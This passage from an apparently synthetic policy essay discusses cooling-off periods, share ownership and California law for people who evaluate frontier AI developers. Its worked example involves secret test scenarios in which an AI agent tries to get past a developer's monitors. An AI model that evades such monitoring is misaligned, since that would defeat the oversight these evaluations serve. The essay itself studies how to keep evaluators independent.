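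A former Anthropic engineer might have spotted this much sooner than an outsider, but she might have designed the labelling herself and been reluctant to call it a flaw. The subcontractor arrangement deals with both possibilities if her task excludes her own work, a condition Brundage and colleagues do not mention.

A long wait would also make former staff much less valuable. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so after a year an engineer's knowledge could be six models out of date.

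### Shares in the developers

Many AI experts own shares in the companies they might assess. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold shares directly in the developer they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, is stricter and would keep anyone who holds shares in the developer off the assessment.

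A cooling-off period doesn't remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares in a developer. An engineer who left a developer five years ago and kept her shares still gains if the company does well. She may be unable to sell them quickly, because many developers are private companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange. A year's wait would help if she used the time to sell.

The proposed rules also don't cover evaluators who own shares in a developer's rivals. Christiano's promise to stay out of all model evaluations at CAISI avoids this problem. Applying the same rule to everyone who owns shares in any developer would be safer, but it could leave very few experienced people to do the evaluations.

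### Why better pay weakens a wait

Developers can offer evaluators a lot of money, although perhaps not in salary. METR, a nonprofit, advertises base salaries that are competitive with those at the top AI companies. On an older recruitment page, METR said its pay matched technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "excluding equity". METR has no shares to give its staff, so shares probably account for much of the gap in total pay.

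Suppose an evaluation firm and an AI developer both pay a salary of $350,000, and the developer adds $500,000 of shares a year. An evaluator who has to wait a year before joining the developer misses one grant of shares. But if she then works there for four years, she still receives $2 million of shares on top of her salary. The wait makes the job less attractive but removes little of the temptation to please the developer.

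Delay also matters less to a developer that hires engineers all the time than to a company that needs a finance chief now. The developer can tell a promising evaluator to apply again when the waiting period ends. A waiting period would therefore deter favours to prospective employers less than it does in auditing, except where the evaluator wants a particular senior post.

The hope of a job could also make evaluators work harder, as it seems to have done for the rating analysts Kempf studied. A developer that wants to improve its monitoring has good reason to hire the person who found the most flaws in it. But those analysts could prove themselves on deals from many banks, while an evaluator who spends weeks inside one of a handful of developers has fewer chances to do so.

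### What it costs a developer to lose its evaluator

The American audit rule works largely because a listed company must have an independent auditor. Most AI developers could lose an evaluator with much less trouble. If they agreed to the evaluation voluntarily, they can ask another organisation to do it or go without. The evaluator would then lose its access, and the public would no longer get its reports. Under a copy of the audit rule, a developer that disliked a strict evaluator could disqualify the whole organisation for a year by hiring its best assessor.

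The evaluator may also depend more on the developer than an audit firm does on a client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. They doubt that AI evaluators could stay below those limits, because there are so few frontier developers. METR would not lose fees if a developer stopped working with it, but it could not replace the access that the developer gives it.

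From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to have yearly audits. Kalkar and colleagues say that the auditors must be financially independent of the developers. If the state also disqualified auditors whose lead assessor had just joined the developer, the developer would have to find another auditor before the next deadline. This would penalise the developer, provided that another qualified auditor existed. If only three organisations could do the work, the state might be reluctant to disqualify one.

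A lawmaker could reduce the risk that a developer uses hiring to get rid of a strict evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a fund whose administrator would choose each developer's evaluator. A developer could still disqualify an evaluator by hiring from it, but could not choose a more lenient replacement. Alternatively, the evaluator could continue while an outsider reviews its work at the developer's expense.

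### How long an evaluator's knowledge stays useful

An evaluator who joins a developer may still know her old organisation's secret tests, though she has little to reveal about weaknesses she has already reported. SecureBio, for example, keeps one set of tasks private from everyone outside the organisation. It compares a model's performance on these with its performance on its other tasks, since a model that does much better on the others may have seen them before. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. A former employee who remembered the private tasks could undo these precautions until SecureBio wrote new tasks.

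An evaluator can limit how much any one person knows. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which restrict information to the people who need it. But these limits have the least effect on the people who most need a waiting period, because whoever leads an assessment usually needs to know nearly everything about it.

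A rule based on the international code for accountants could require the evaluator to wait until somebody else has led one complete assessment with new tests, instead of waiting a fixed number of months. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish reports at least every three months. At that pace the wait could be far shorter than a year, but under the Illinois law it would be about a year.

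They also want evaluators to work inside AI developers continuously. A continuous assessment has no end date, so the cooling-off period would have to start on a date that outsiders can check, such as the publication date of the last report the person worked on.

### Keeping enough evaluators

The number of recruits lost because of a waiting period depends on how many employers it covers. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. If the waiting period covered only the developer an evaluator had assessed, someone who had assessed only Anthropic could still go straight to any of the other four. If it also covered that developer's competitors, as Charnock and colleagues suggest it might, she could not go straight to any of them.

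The wider version mainly protects the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues mention waiting periods among the ways to reassure companies that worry about evaluators seeing their intellectual property. A developer may well refuse to give evaluators access without some such protection, but the protection has little to do with whether the evaluator is honest. A confidentiality agreement addresses the same worry without barring evaluators from most of the industry, although the developer would find it harder to police.

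There is little evidence on how many people a narrow cooling-off period would deter. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated small effects for American officials, but those officials could still take any job, so the estimates are a poor guide. AI evaluators are also fewer and have better-paid alternatives. An organisation with ten qualified people would be noticeably weaker if two of them had stayed at a developer because of the rule.

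The field may grow. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. A large firm could rotate staff more easily than METR can, though people without experience with frontier AI would need time to learn.

### Would California law void a waiting period?

METR and Redwood Research are based in Berkeley, California, where a cooling-off period in their employment contracts would very probably be void, however short or narrow. Since 2024, with a few statutory exceptions, the state's ban on non-compete agreements has applied to employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", and employers have broken the law by including such a clause. The ban also covers contracts signed outside California, so an evaluation organization in another state could have trouble enforcing a cooling-off period against a former employee who moved to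 San Francisco.

Withholding money from people who leave is also risky. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), California's Supreme Court ruled that a company could not end a retired employee's pension as a penalty for joining a competitor. An evaluator that withheld a bonus from staff who joined a developer would probably face the same objection.

The evaluator could instead ask the developer to promise not to hire the people who assess it, but the law on this is less clear. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeals court refused to enforce a clause that barred a consulting firm's client from hiring any of the firm's employees for a year. The client had hired a man who had never worked on its project. The court left open whether a narrower clause, limited to employees who had worked for the client, would be valid.

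A promise covering only the assessment team is closer to that narrower clause. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should weigh the purpose and effects of restrictions in contracts between businesses before striking them down. But the 2024 changes extended the ban to contracts that the restricted worker did not sign. Agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can also break competition law. An evaluator would be unwise to rely on such a promise without legal advice.

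A rule about the organisation's independence avoids most of these difficulties. A law could provide that an evaluator is not independent of a developer that has hired the evaluator's lead assessor within the past year. The assessor could take the job without breaking a promise. The Californian ban voids contracts, so it would not apply to a statute or licence condition. American audit firms operate in California under a federal rule of this kind.

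A cooling-off rule would have to come from a body that can withhold a status evaluators or developers need, such as the agency that will approve verification organisations in California or the Commerce Department under the federal bills. The AI Evaluator Forum could decline to recognise assessments that broke the rule, but developers do not need its recognition. Competing evaluators that agreed on a rule restricting their staff might also breach competition law.

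An evaluator worried about losing its status might want to make its staff promise not to leave, but that promise would be void. The evaluator would have to rely on the developer to delay hiring them. A developer will do this only if it needs the evaluator to remain independent, so this kind of cooling-off rule will be weak while evaluation is voluntary.

### An evaluator with a job offer

Suppose an evaluation organisation has eight people who can carry out assessments inside AI developers. One of them leads an assessment of how a developer monitors its AI agents, and the organisation publishes her report on 30 April 2027. The organisation plans to return in September and in March 2028. For these assessments it uses 40 secret scenarios in which an agent tries to get past the monitors, and it tells the developer only the overall score. On 10 May, the developer offers her a job running its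 monitoring team.

Under a one-year wait that starts with the report, she cannot join the developer until 30 April 2028. Her colleagues will have carried out two more assessments by then. But the wait alone does not require her to mention the offer or anyone to check her report. She could spend the year assessing the developer's rivals while knowing where she will work next. If the organisation never changes its scenarios, she will know all 40 when she joins.

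Under safeguards like those the Independence Standards Board chose for auditors in 2000, she must report the offer promptly. The organisation takes her off the developer's assessment, and somebody who did not work on it checks her report and repeats some of the tests. She can start the new job in June. The organisation has to write new scenarios before September. If each takes two days, 40 scenarios will occupy four of the remaining seven people for four weeks, or 80 working days in total. It also has to find a leader for the September assessment who will not defer to her, which may be hard if she trained most of the team.

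With both, the organisation checks her report straight away and has more time to write the new scenarios. She shouldn't write them, because she may later run the monitors they test. She probably shouldn't assess rival developers either, so the organisation may have little for her to do for almost a year. She might turn the offer down, or join a developer the rule doesn't cover.

| | One-year wait | Safeguards | Both |
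|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | 30 April 2028 | June 2027 | 30 April 2028 |
| Further assessments before she starts | Two | None | Two |
| Does someone have to check her report? | No | Yes | Yes |
| When must new scenarios be ready? | No requirement | September 2027 | First assessment after she starts |
| Main weakness | She may keep the offer secret | Former colleagues question her within months | She may have little to do for a year |

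The safeguards do more than the wait to address any favours she has already done, because someone checks her report, but the wait gives the next two assessments more protection. The wait may also make a favour slightly less tempting, though in this example the developer could keep a job open for her until it ends.

If she joined in June despite the wait, an American-style rule would bar her old organisation from the September assessment. In 2027 the developer could simply cancel the assessment. If the developer needed an independent audit under Illinois law in 2028, it would have to find another organisation.

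As a compromise, the wait could end once somebody else has led a full assessment. If the September team used new scenarios and published its report on 31 October 2027, she could start the next day, six months after her own report. The developer would then have a reason to let the evaluators in on time, because delaying their visit would also delay her start as head of monitoring.
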